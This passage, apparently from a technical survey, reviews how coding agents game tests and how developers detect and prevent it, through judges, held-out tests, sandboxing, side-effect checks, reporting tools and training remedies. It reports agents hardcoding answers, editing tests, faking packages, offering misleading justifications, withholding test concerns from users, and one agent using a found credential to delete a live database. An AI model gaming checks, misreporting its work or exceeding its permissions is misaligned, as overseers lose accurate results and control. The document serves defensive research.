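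The researchers reviewed 27 suspicious cases by hand, including all those an automatic check had flagged as possible cheating. Measured against that review, GPT-5 as judge wrongly flagged about 1% of solutions and missed 16.7% of the cheats. The true miss rate could be higher, because the researchers assumed that solutions no check had flagged were honest. Both known misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. Since the judge wasn't given the tests, code written to match the wrong answer may have looked like an ordinary mistake.

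Held-out tests did less well. Of the fourteen solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, seven were cheats, three were heuristics, and four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every held-out test.

The record of changed files flagged six runs, all by Gemini CLI. In five, the agent had deleted the test script after its solution had passed, apparently to tidy up. In the sixth, it had edited the script to remove the time limit, which the researchers counted as cheating. All six solutions passed the held-out tests. A record of edits is good evidence of what an agent did to the tests, but it doesn't show whether the program is correct.

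### Why held-out tests reveal more on long tasks

On these short problems, held-out tests added little to what the judge had already found. But in SpecBench, where agents build whole programs, held-out tests revealed gaps of tens of percentage points.

Part of the explanation is how the researchers chose the tests. EvilGenie's held-out tests are a random sample from the same set as the tests the agent could see. They catch a lookup table, which fails on nearly every new input, but they often miss a solution that is only occasionally wrong. A program that fails on 2% of such inputs has an 82% chance of passing ten random ones (0.98¹⁰). SpecBench's held-out tests deliberately differ from the visible ones by using features in combination.

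Larger programs also have more combinations of features that can fail. A contest problem usually requires one function, but a program with 20 features has 190 pairs of features, and testing each feature alone checks none of those pairs.

The most useful held-out tests therefore check something the visible tests don't. For the shop, ten more tests of SPRING10 would be less useful than one that applies VIP20 to an order that already has another discount.

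### A judge that reads the whole session

The judging task in EvilGenie was easy because the judge could read a complete solution in one file. ImpossibleBench is a harder test of a judge, and any pass on one of its contradictory tasks is known to be a cheat. ImpossibleBench gave two models transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' own explanations.

| Tasks | Cheating transcripts | Share detected |
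|---|---|---|
| Short problems from LiveCodeBench | 193 | 86–89% |
| Repository tasks from SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 2,371 | 42–50% |
| Repository tasks from SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4 as judge | 2,371 | 57–65% |

More information did not always help the judge, because some of it was the agent's own justification. One task was to make Django stop using an outdated name for a database setting. The altered test required the outdated name to take precedence when both were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and said it was preserving "backward compatibility". Claude Opus 4, as the judge, accepted the explanation, although the code contradicted the task.

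Both judges date from 2025. A newer model might catch more, but newer agents may also write more convincing explanations. Rajan's judge was often wrong about which new tests would block a bad patch, and running the tests exposed the errors. A judge is therefore more useful for deciding what to run than for deciding whether a patch is good.

False alarms also matter when cheating is rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 patches are cheats, and a judge has the error rates that GPT-5 had in EvilGenie. The judge would catch 83 of the 100 cheats and wrongly flag 99 honest patches, so more than half of its warnings would be false. That share would be higher on complex work if the judge were less accurate there. Gabor and colleagues note that METR used a judge on longer tasks and reported the same miss rate but a false-alarm rate of 4.6%.

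### Changes that the final code does not show

Suppose again that an agent passes the shop's tests by moving every coupon's date forward a day in the shared database. A judge that reads only the code has no evidence of this, and held-out tests that use the same database will pass. Differential testing would even make the developers' fix look wrong, because with the altered date the fix accepts SPRING10 on 1 April.

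The next table shows which evidence would reveal three of the changes. In the second change, the agent uses a command to set the test clock back, runs the tests and then restores the correct time.

| Evidence | SPRING10 branch | Clock changed and restored | Database dates moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final code | yes | no | no |
| List of changed files in the repository | yes | no | no |
| Database and settings, before and after | no | no | yes |
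| Record of the agent's commands | yes | yes | yes |

The record of commands can also miss changes. If the agent writes code that alters the database whenever the tests run, the record may show only an ordinary test command. Comparing the database before and after would still expose the change. A reviewer therefore needs the diff, the record of actions and the state of the systems that the agent could reach.

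Some evaluations already check some of what a run leaves behind. Chen, Zhu and colleagues count a repair as correct only if the repaired program produces the same output and leaves the same files as the old one. Dropping the file check would not have changed any verdict in their study, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't show how much it catches. For SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, TestJack examines the final state of the agent's container, not just a patch.

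Records of actions are less common. Thaman points out that the software Kwa and colleagues used in a 2025 study of long programming tasks could not detect cheating, so an agent that cheated would have received a higher score.

Somebody also has to read the record, and ImpossibleBench shows how much a language model can miss in a long one. Fixed rules are more dependable where they apply. The shop could flag every write to the coupon table during a task that should change only code, without asking a judge what the agent intended. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) goes further and plants shortcuts whose use the environment can detect automatically. This kind of check definitively detects the use of a planted shortcut, but it misses any other shortcut the agent finds.

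## Limiting what the agent and its program can change

GenProg and the other early repair tools could edit only a program's source code, so their developers had little reason to protect the test files. But one program that GenProg had edited deleted the expected answers, because it could write to the disk when the test harness ran it.

A limit on what an agent may edit is therefore different from a limit on what the edited program may do when it runs. Suppose the shop's agent may change only the body of `is_valid`, and writes this:

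```python
def is_valid(coupon):
    coupon.expires += one_day
    save(coupon)
    return today() < coupon.expires
```

The edit changes only the permitted function. If every test starts with fresh data, the function returns the right answer for SPRING10 and VIP20 on 30 March, 31 March and 1 April. But each call also moves the stored expiry date forward by a day, so a coupon checked daily never expires. If the program lacked permission to write to the coupon data during the tests, `save` would raise an error and the test would fail.

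The table lists the usual protective measures and what each one prevents in the shop's case.

| Measure | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Make the test files read-only | Reversing the assertion or adding a skip marker |
| Restore tests and fixtures before scoring | The same, and moving the date in the fixture |
| Apply only the code change to a fresh copy | Setting the clock back, or skipping the test through the settings |
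| Run the judge in a separate process or machine | Ending the test process early, or replacing the test function |
| Score on a new copy of the database | Moving dates in the shared database |
| Fix the clock and the package versions | Installing a date library that treats expiry dates differently |
| Deny the program write access during tests | Saving a later expiry date from inside `is_valid` |

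None of them stops the SPRING10 branch, which changes only permitted code and writes nothing.

### Read-only tests and hidden tests

In ImpossibleBench, Zhong and colleagues compared three levels of access to the tests on their impossible SWE-bench tasks. Agents could read and edit the tests, only read them, or not see them at all.

Hiding the tests brought the cheating rate close to zero. An agent that can't see an altered test doesn't know which wrong answer would pass it, so the low rate reflects a lack of opportunity and is little evidence of honesty. Most of the few remaining passes seemed to come from solutions that agents had made more general in case the tests were unusual.

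However, agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks when they couldn't see the tests, probably because tests often specify details that a bug report leaves out. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still special-case the inputs or redefine equality. Zhong and colleagues recommend either hiding the tests or making them read-only. Read-only access is usually more practical for everyday development, because developers want the agent to run the tests as it works.

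Ordinary file permissions can enforce this if the agent runs under its own user account. Harbor, a framework for running agents on tasks in containers, lets a task's author choose that account. The restriction should cover fixtures, snapshots and test settings as well as the test files.

### Scoring a fresh copy

Restoring the tests and fixtures before scoring works even if the agent could edit them. A stricter method is to apply only the agent's code change to a fresh copy of the project, which also discards altered settings, extra packages and processes still running.

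*AppEval* (2026), a benchmark for repairing mobile apps, keeps test and program changes in separate patches. Before each check, its harness resets the repository to the same clean version, then builds and reinstalls the app. The test must fail on the faulty app and pass on the corrected one.

Somebody still has to decide which files count as code. SWE-bench's harness restored the known test files but kept the added configuration file that turned every result into a pass. Listing the files that may change is safer than listing the files to restore, since an agent can add a file that nobody thought of. For the coupon bug, the list would contain one source file.

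A clean rerun doesn't help when the trick is in the code itself, as in some of the wrong fixes Rajan found in a coding model's training data. One skipped a step whenever a path contained the exact text the test used. Another checked for the test's random seeds and returned answers from a table the agent had written.

### Keeping the judge out of reach

In May 2026, Harbor (2026) added an option to run the judge in a different sandbox from the agent, copying across only the files that the task's author lists. Prime Intellect, which provides software for training agents, also supports tasks with a separate judge. The grader in Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark likewise runs outside the agent's sandbox and reads only one output folder.

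A judge that is separated from the agent can still be exposed to the agent's program. The judge can just read a data file, but it has to run code, and that code may then end the judge's process or interfere with it in other ways. This helps explain why isolated grading alone still let many attacks through in Zeng and colleagues' experiment.

The program therefore needs its own restrictions. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes running submitted functions in child processes that cannot create files, start other processes or open network connections. The expected answers are stored outside the agent's workspace, so a program like GenProg's would not have found them there to delete.

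The researchers also tested the judge before using it. It had to reject forged success messages, early exits and hardcoded answers. For one kind of task, it had to accept the original version of a library and reject a version with a planted fault. Accepting the original mattered because a judge that rejected everything would have passed all the other checks.

Benchmark developers sometimes add isolation only after something has gone wrong. The first run of *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) was not isolated, and an audit led its developers to discard the results. In the new version, the agent can write only to the current task's folder, and its container doesn't hold the hidden tests or reference solutions. If the isolation can't start, the harness records a failure instead of running the agent unprotected. The container still has network access, so the developers claim only that the agent cannot reach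 the benchmark's files on disk.

### Disposable services and hermetic tests

A database or online service needs a disposable copy too, so that nothing the agent does there outlasts the run. For *Agent-Diff*, Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026) wrote 224 tasks that involve Slack, Google Calendar, the file service Box and the project tracker Linear. They couldn't copy those companies' servers, so they built replicas from public documentation. Each run gets its own database with the same starting data.

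The replicas have to match the real services only for the requests the tasks need, so an agent that tries something else may get a response the real service would never give. A shop that tested against a replica of its payment provider would have the same problem.

Starting with a new copy is more reliable than repairing a used one. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) ran scripted mistakes on four relational databases and then tried to undo them. The vendors' minimum backup procedures recovered every protected row that was lost. But on MySQL and MariaDB, an administrator account created by one of the mistakes remained after the restoration, because the backup covered only the application's own databases. If an agent had given a test account staff rights, restoring the coupon table would not remove those rights.

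A test run is hermetic if its result depends only on declared, fixed inputs, including the clock and the versions of all packages. If the coupon test used the computer's real clock, the broken program would pass on 30 March and fail on 31 March. Kaya and colleagues fixed the version of their database software by digest, a fingerprint of its exact contents, because a version label can later point to different contents.

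The wrong version of a package can also change what an agent does. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing JSON data. The task's container included a version of jq from after the fix, so the agent couldn't reproduce the bug. The agent concluded that the bug had already been fixed and became more inclined to search for the published fix.

Cursor's stricter harness removes the project's history before the agent starts, restores it for scoring, and blocks network access except to approved package registries. Under these restrictions, the SWE-bench Pro score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point, which suggests that the restrictions do little harm to honest work.

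### Checking what else changed

Limits on access don't cover changes that an agent has permission to make but nobody asked for. A practical frame condition compares the environment before the run, E, with the environment afterwards, E′. The run is acceptable only if the tests pass and

changes(E, E′) ⊆ A

where A is the set of allowed changes. Checking whether a coupon is valid should change nothing, so A is empty for `is_valid`. The version that saves a later date would fail this check even though it passes the tests on a clean copy.

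*Agent-Diff* applies this rule to whole databases. After each run, the software lists every record that the agent added, deleted or modified. Each change must match an expected one or affect only an ignored field, such as the time of the last update. The agent fails the task if it makes any other change.

The comparison has to cover everything. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) describes a benchmark harness whose query tool silently returned only the first 100 rows of a table unless asked for more. The researchers had to override that limit because it could have hidden changes in later rows. They also recorded the database before the harness's clean-up deleted it. One of their categories is for runs in which the agent said it had refused the task but had changed something anyway. *OS-Omni* (2026), a computer-use benchmark, includes similar file checks that look for forbidden paths and compare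 a folder's contents with an exact list.

A system can also check changes before they become permanent. In one example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), an agent has to import 200 customers into a database. The system first works out the 200 expected rows, then runs the agent's commands in a transaction, a group of changes that the database can still undo. If the changes differ from the approved ones, the system cancels them all. Only counting the rows would miss an import of 200 customers with one wrong name. Only reading the agent's commands can also miss errors. In one test, a hidden trigger in the database changed a second table although the commands were the same as before.

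### AppWorld and the duplicate payment request

The AppWorld benchmark checks for unrequested changes. According to *ProST* (2025), it simulates nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Spotify and the payment service Venmo, and has 750 tasks. Handwritten assertions check the final state of the database.

In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested how well these checks work. In one task, the agent must send a Venmo request to each coworker who hasn't paid for a work dinner. The correct solution sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last one, so one coworker got two requests, and the run still passed.

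AppWorld's assertions for this task check which tables changed and whether any existing request was edited or deleted. They also match each new request to the person who should receive it. But the duplicate had the same recipient as a correct request, and no assertion counts the requests.

Abrich repeated the final action in 48 tasks built from 16 templates. The repeat changed the stored data in five templates, and AppWorld's tests caught the change in three of them. Adding a count to the tests for the other two made them reject all six duplicates and still accept the correct runs. But the count catches only duplicates. In an older run of a task about a song queue, the agent had also started playing music, and both versions of the tests accepted the run.

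Agents sometimes repeat such requests without being told to. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request created the same one twice. All 29 failed, so none passed undeservedly. If a developer trained an agent on the two faulty templates, a duplicate would earn the same reward as a correct run, so training would neither encourage nor discourage duplicates.

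Abrich's audit of WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, shows why evidence of a change has to be stored where the agent's next action can't remove it. In these tasks, a script in the web page sets a flag if the agent fills in a field that isn't part of the task. Submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the checker ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. In a further test, a modified checker that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

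In both benchmarks, the tests caught every planted omission and wrong value that left the task undone or incorrect. But Abrich wrote the faulty runs after reading the checkers' code, so the contrast partly reflects where he looked for weaknesses. The audit shows that the tests have gaps, but it doesn't measure how often agents make the errors those tests miss.

### Listing the allowed changes

A is the difficult part of the formula. Even a correct repair of the coupon bug may leave behind compiled files, test logs and new timestamps, and installing one package can create thousands of files. A short list of allowed changes will therefore cause false alarms, but a long one may include the change that hides the fault.

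People also disagree about what a request permits. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents SABench, a benchmark of 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, each with a list of the changes the user has authorised. For example, a request to answer a customer's email doesn't authorise a comment on the related internal ticket. The benchmark checks every successful write by the agent against this list, so it also catches changes the agent later reverses, which a comparison of the start and end states would miss.

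Of the runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change. That figure includes ambiguous tasks, in which the agent should have asked a question and any change counts as a violation. The rate was 4.1% on the other tasks.

Three people reviewed a sample of the changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. Their judgement matched the benchmark's in 72 of the 78 cases where a clear majority of them agreed, but for some changes there was no majority. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation as violations halves the share of all runs with a violation, from 15.2% to 7.6%.

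SABench doesn't cover programming. Its developers say a version for coding agents would need permissions for particular files and paths, a way to read changes from a diff, and a check that the program does what the user wanted. They see unnecessary edits to unrelated files, tests or dependencies as the natural equivalent of a stray email.

Researchers who study side-effect penalties try to avoid such lists. Abrich cites relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018), which lowers an agent's reward when its actions make other states harder to reach. Deleting the coupon table without a backup would incur a large penalty because nobody could recover the data. Moving one expiry date would incur only a small penalty because anyone can move it back, yet that change is enough to hide the bug. Such penalties are therefore better suited to preventing irreversible damage than to protecting a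 test result. Abrich suggests adding a comparison of end states to the training reward, but did not train a model to try it.

### When the limits get in the way

Some tasks require a change to a fixture or a setting, so a rule that discards every such change will reject the correct solution. A developer can have the agent submit these changes as a separate patch, then score the code with and without them. If the code passes only with the separate patch, somebody needs to read that patch before accepting it.

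When a task involves systems that a developer can't copy, the remaining protection is to give the agent as few permissions as possible and keep backups where it can't reach them. Kaya and colleagues describe an April 2026 case in which an agent at the company PocketOS had a credential problem during a staging task. It found a more powerful access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The company's backups were on the same volume, but the hosting provider had its own and recovered the data.

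Narrow permissions also offer limited protection. Kaya and colleagues gave small open-weight models database tasks that contained hazards, using either the default account or one with the vendor's recommended minimum rights. The restricted accounts generally couldn't drop whole tables, but most could still delete individual rows. On PostgreSQL, MySQL and two other systems, the restrictions left the loss of original data almost unchanged, although the researchers chose that measure after the experiment. The shop has the same problem because its tests need permission to update coupons, which also lets the agent change their dates.

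A simulation can replace a system that is too risky to let an agent change. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) uses a simulated company. In most tasks, the simulation rejects every change, reports the rejection to the agent and records the attempt. This safely shows what an agent would attempt, but a coding agent often needs a change to take effect before it can test the next step. In a few tasks, the simulation reports success without changing anything, so a later query could mislead the agent.

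Isolation also takes time and effort, and it can limit what a check can inspect. Harbor's judge has access only to the files that the task's author copied, so it can't inspect a running server, for example. *AppEval*'s harness has to rebuild and reinstall the app for every check, and it locks the test device so that other runs can't interfere. According to Harbor's documentation, sandboxed evaluations are often slow anyway because agents take many turns, and it recommends running many in parallel. A developer with one agent and one bug can let the agent run quick tests in its own workspace and save the slow, fully isolated run for the finished patch.

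## Instructions, permission to stop and changes to training

Developers can tell a coding agent not to cheat, give it a way to stop and report a problem, or change what its training rewards. Classical program repair had no counterpart to these remedies. GenProg, for example, couldn't read an instruction or report that a test was wrong. The evidence therefore comes from experiments in 2025 and 2026.

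### Telling an agent not to cheat

Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on ImpossibleBench's short problems, using the version in which one assertion contradicts another. All four prompts banned changes to the tests but differed in their other instructions.

| Prompt | Instructions besides the ban |
|---|---|
| A | Follow the specification and pass all tests |
| B | Follow the specification |
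| C | Follow the specification and explain any faulty tests; correct code matters more than passing them |
| D | Follow the specification; on finding a faulty test, stop, explain it and don't shape the code to pass it |

With prompt A or B, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the tasks. With prompt D, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. The prompt did not significantly affect their scores on the original, solvable problems.

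The agents in this experiment could hardly have broken the ban on changing tests, because they received the tests as text, had no tools for editing files and sent back only a function. Any cheating had to be in the function's code. Prompt D also banned that kind of cheating and included instructions on what to do instead.

Stricter wording helped much less on repository tasks. Replacing a prompt like B with one like D lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. One likely reason is that a short problem puts the specification and the contradictory assertions side by side. In a repository, the agent has to find the contradiction among many files and can more easily mistake a bad test for a real requirement. It also has tools, which give it more ways to cheat.

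An agent can also recognise that a rule applies and still break it. In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) asked agents to set up software projects so that the projects' tests would pass. Each project needed a package the agent could not obtain, such as one on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent wrote a fake package or changed the tests.

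In one set of runs, Qwen3.5 Plus worked inside SetupX, an existing system for setting up projects. Without a rule against fake packages, the model cheated in all 16 runs. Matter then added a rule that banned stand-ins and told the agent to report that the project could not be set up. The model still cheated in 15 of 24 runs. When the rule was in the project's guide for contributors instead, it cheated in 21 of 24, partly because in many runs the agent never opened the file.

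In one run, the agent noted that the rule forbade a stand-in, then built one anyway and called it "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround". The agent had read the rule, so making it more prominent might not have been enough. Such statements don't necessarily reveal why an agent acted as it did.

### Giving the agent a way out

Prompt D instructed agents to stop if they found a faulty test, but ImpossibleBench's main experiments required them to keep working for a fixed number of turns. Letting agents resubmit after feedback on each failed attempt raised the average pass rate across all models from 80% to 83% on solvable repository tasks, but it also raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on impossible ones.

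Zhong and colleagues then let agents that found an error in the task submit a fixed phrase asking for human help, which ended the run immediately. On the conflicting repository tasks, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Scores on the solvable tasks fell only slightly.

Agents need permission to stop because the usual objective counts only passing tests. An agent that correctly reports a faulty test gets the same score as one that writes nonsense, so training rewards successful shortcuts but not reporting the fault. Permission to stop didn't change what the models had learned, but it let them follow an instruction they already had and prevented further demands to try again.

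Two studies from 2026 separately tested giving agents a way out of the task and giving them instructions. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (Gomez, 2026) gave eight models nine EvilGenie contest problems with faulty tests. Some agents got a tool for reporting problems, some got a written policy that banned editing tests and hardcoding outputs, and some got both. Each row of the table covers 360 runs.

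| Added to the basic set-up | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction not to cheat | 16.9% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% |
| Written policy | 9.7% |
| Policy and reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models never cheated, and two Gemini models accounted for all 19 remaining cases. The agents solved about as many problems as before (52.5%, compared with 50.6%), so they were not just giving up.

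The reports were also useful, since 153 of the 154 correctly identified the fault in the tests. Agents often noticed problems without telling the user. They mentioned a concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of all 1,800 runs, but in their final answer in only 11.8%.

Gomez excluded models that cheated in fewer than 8% of the initial runs, so 23.6% overstates how often models in general cheat on these problems. Nine problems are also too few to show how well the remedies would work on other tasks. The prompt that introduced the tool said that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so even the agents given only the tool got some advice.

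Matter tried the same policy and tool on two of the projects with missing packages, using a simpler agent built for the purpose. The table shows in how many of 16 runs the agent cheated.

| Added to the basic set-up | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16 |
| Reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 | 5 |
| The same, plus a rule against stand-in packages | 2 | 0 |
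| Prompt D, adapted to missing packages | 3 | 0 |
| The same, plus a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model ever used the reporting tool when it was the only addition. Gomez's policy was written with tests in mind and didn't clearly cover fake packages, which may be why it needed the extra rule. With the adapted prompt D, Qwen obeyed the rule in all but three runs, but all 13 of its honest runs continued to the 60-step limit. When filing a report ended the run, Qwen reported the problem in 15 of 16 runs and never cheated, though the difference between three cheats and none could be due to chance.

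These remedies did not make agents give up on a third project, which they could set up honestly. The agents succeeded in every run and never filed a false report.

The results help explain GPT-5's fall from 54% to 9%. Zhong and colleagues added a way to exit to a prompt that already told agents to stop at faulty tests, so the improvement came from the two together. A way to exit may help much less without a clear instruction to stop.

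Other parts of the prompt can also undermine the instruction. When Matter added the best combination to Repo2Run, another set-up system, Qwen still cheated in 13 of 16 runs. Repo2Run's own prompt stressed passing the tests, and the system repeated that goal after every step. With a different prompt and no reminders, Qwen never cheated.

For the shop, the developer could improve on a weak instruction like "make the last-day test pass, and don't cheat" by telling the agent that the printed terms determine which coupons are valid, and that it may change only `is_valid`. The developer could also tell the agent to stop and report the problem if the test contradicts the terms, or if passing it requires changing the fixture, the clock or the database. The developer then has to accept such a report rather than reply "try again".

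### Rewarding a correct report

Developers could also reward agents for reporting problems during training. According to Gomez, OpenAI concluded after the Hugging Face incident that difficult tasks with no safe way to stop had contributed to its agents' behaviour. It proposed graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping. Gomez also describes OpenAI's "confessions", which use reinforcement learning to train a model to disclose its misbehaviour afterwards. That is a different skill from reporting a faulty test before cheating.

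The two-strategy model can be extended to show what such a grader would need to do. Suppose an accepted report earns a reward r, and the grader accepts every correct report but also a fraction f of false ones. As before, honest work passes with probability p, a shortcut passes with probability q, and a reviewer catches a fraction c of the shortcuts. Reporting then earns more than cheating on a broken task, and less than honest work on a sound one, if

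r > q·(1 − c) and r·f < p

With q = 0.9, no reviewer and r = 1, a correct report is worth more than a shortcut. But on a hard task where p = 0.1, the grader must accept fewer than 10% of false reports, or the model will do better by calling the task broken than by attempting it. The developer therefore needs to know which training tasks are broken. Deliberately altered tasks like those in ImpossibleBench could partly meet this need.

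### Filtering tasks and penalising shortcuts

Another option is to remove broken tasks before training. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an AI judge that explores each task's project and checks whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Its best versions had F1 scores of about 95 for clarity and 81 for the match between tests and instructions, where 100 means perfect agreement with human labels.

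Tasks that a Qwen model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than those it often solved. A developer who picks hard tasks by their low pass rate will therefore also pick many broken ones. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three benchmarks and left the third about the same.

The team also penalised shortcuts, after reviewing how often agents used them and how often those runs passed. Overall, 60.0% of runs passed. The pass rate was 47.3% when the agent tampered with expected answers, 41.5% when it tampered with the harness, and 72.3% when it retrieved an existing solution. These figures suggest that retrieving a solution was the shortcut most likely to spread in training. They don't show that tampering lowers the chance of a pass, because agents may tamper mainly when a task is already going badly.

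A monitor then checked each training run's commands, network access and file edits for suspicious patterns, and the team reduced the reward when the monitor found one. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked for new shortcuts to add to the list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

| Result | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
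| Passed with no flagged shortcut | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The total pass rate fell, so a developer looking only at that number would have preferred the model that cheated more. The improvement in honest passes is less certain than it looks, because the same monitor set the penalties and counted the shortcuts. Any shortcut it missed was counted as an honest pass. Most of the patterns the team lists involve finding a published fix, so the result is weaker evidence about special-casing or edited tests.

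Training against a monitor can also teach a model to conceal its shortcuts instead of giving them up.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the counting problem by using a task whose true answer is easy to check. The researchers gave small models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another. A model could solve the puzzle, change its numbers or rewrite the test. The researchers first trained the models on 15,599 passing answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were cheats. After reinforcement learning, one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheated in 96% of its final runs.

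They then compared several remedies on that model. All of them brought cheating below 20%, but their effects on honest success differed greatly:

- **Banning test changes in the training prompt** reduced cheating quickly. But with the stricter of two wordings, honest success fell to zero, and with the milder one it levelled off near 40%.
- **Penalising detected cheats** reduced cheating more slowly, but honest success kept improving.
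- **Removing the cheats from the initial training data** kept cheating near zero and produced the highest honest success rate, about 78%.

The prompt results show why a remedy shouldn't be judged only by how much cheating it prevents, since a model that solves nothing can have a cheating rate of zero. The penalties worked well partly because the researchers could detect every successful cheat. Cheating on this task always required changing one of the given files, so comparing the files would have been enough to detect it, but that method would not catch a SPRING10 branch.

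Even perfect detection may not discourage cheating if the penalty is too small. If every cheat loses three-quarters of its reward, a shortcut with q = 0.9 still earns 0.225 on average, compared with 0.1 for honest work on a task where p = 0.1.

### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting seems to do the opposite of all this. During training, the developer adds a line to the prompt saying that the shortcut is acceptable, then removes the line before using the model. The aim is to change what the model learns from being rewarded for a shortcut. A model rewarded for cheating when the prompt forbids it may learn to disregard its developers' wishes more generally, but a model that takes a permitted shortcut is still obeying the prompt.

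Anthropic tested inoculation prompting and other remedies on models that learned to cheat in its coding environments and then misbehaved in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the results and describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable of the remedies tested. With it, the models still cheated but didn't go on to misbehave more widely.

Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 ImpossibleBench problems. In the prompt, they described the available shortcuts and, in some runs, added that passing the tests was the only goal and that reward hacking counted as good behaviour. The inoculated models learned to cheat, but in tests that included opportunities to blackmail someone or frame a colleague, they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Another replication, which used different models, found no measurable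 benefit.

They also tried replacing the prompt with about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Models trained on these documents spoke favourably of reward hacking, but after learning to cheat, they misbehaved more than models that had received no inoculation. A model's stated view of cheating was therefore a poor predictor of what it would learn from cheating.

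Inoculation prompting limits what else a model learns from a shortcut, but it leaves the loophole open, and training can still reward the shortcut. The shortcut may still become rarer once the inoculation line is removed from the prompt. In *Countdown-Code*, cheating nearly disappeared when Khalifa and colleagues removed the line, although honest success had dropped early in training and only partly recovered.

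The misbehaviour can also come back. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in every training prompt. The model behaved well in standard tests without that line, but it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions when its prompt contained other lines, including harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, even a prompt that meant the opposite of the inoculation line could bring the unwanted behaviour back.

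These experiments used fine-tuning on fixed examples, not reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, the harmless and opposite prompts no longer triggered misbehaviour. The exact inoculation line still produced harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when the training answers came from another model.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers produce internal activity in the model similar to that produced by the inoculation line. This similarity predicts a trigger's strength better than similar wording does, and developers might use it to find triggers before releasing a model. Applying the inoculation earlier in training, with an invented word to mark the permitted behaviour, doesn't remove the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining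 with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every related cue tested increased misbehaviour.

This could matter for coding agents because an inoculation line such as "your only goal is to pass the tests" resembles what a developer might normally type. The trigger experiments did not test that case, but it would be an obvious one to check before using an inoculated model as a coding agent.

### Do the 2025 results hold for newer models?

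Instructions still help, but they remain unreliable on their own. *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, gives these rates of cheating on impossible tasks:

| Model and type of task | No instruction | Told not to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
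| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, operating a computer | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The newer model cheated less and responded better to the instruction. With the instruction, Opus 4.6 cheated only a little less on coding tasks and cheated more often on computer tasks.

Claude Opus 4.1's weak response to an exit is no longer typical of Claude models. In Gomez's study, Claude Fable 5 stopped cheating when it had only the reporting tool. In Ozer and Nti's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol usually did with the same instructions. At least on those tasks, the choice of model mattered more than most wording changes have in other studies.

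A test based on the Hugging Face incident measures whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is allowed to do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and the next-generation GPT-6 Astra in none. The test involves hacking targets rather than test files, so it doesn't show how often Astra would special-case a faulty test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.
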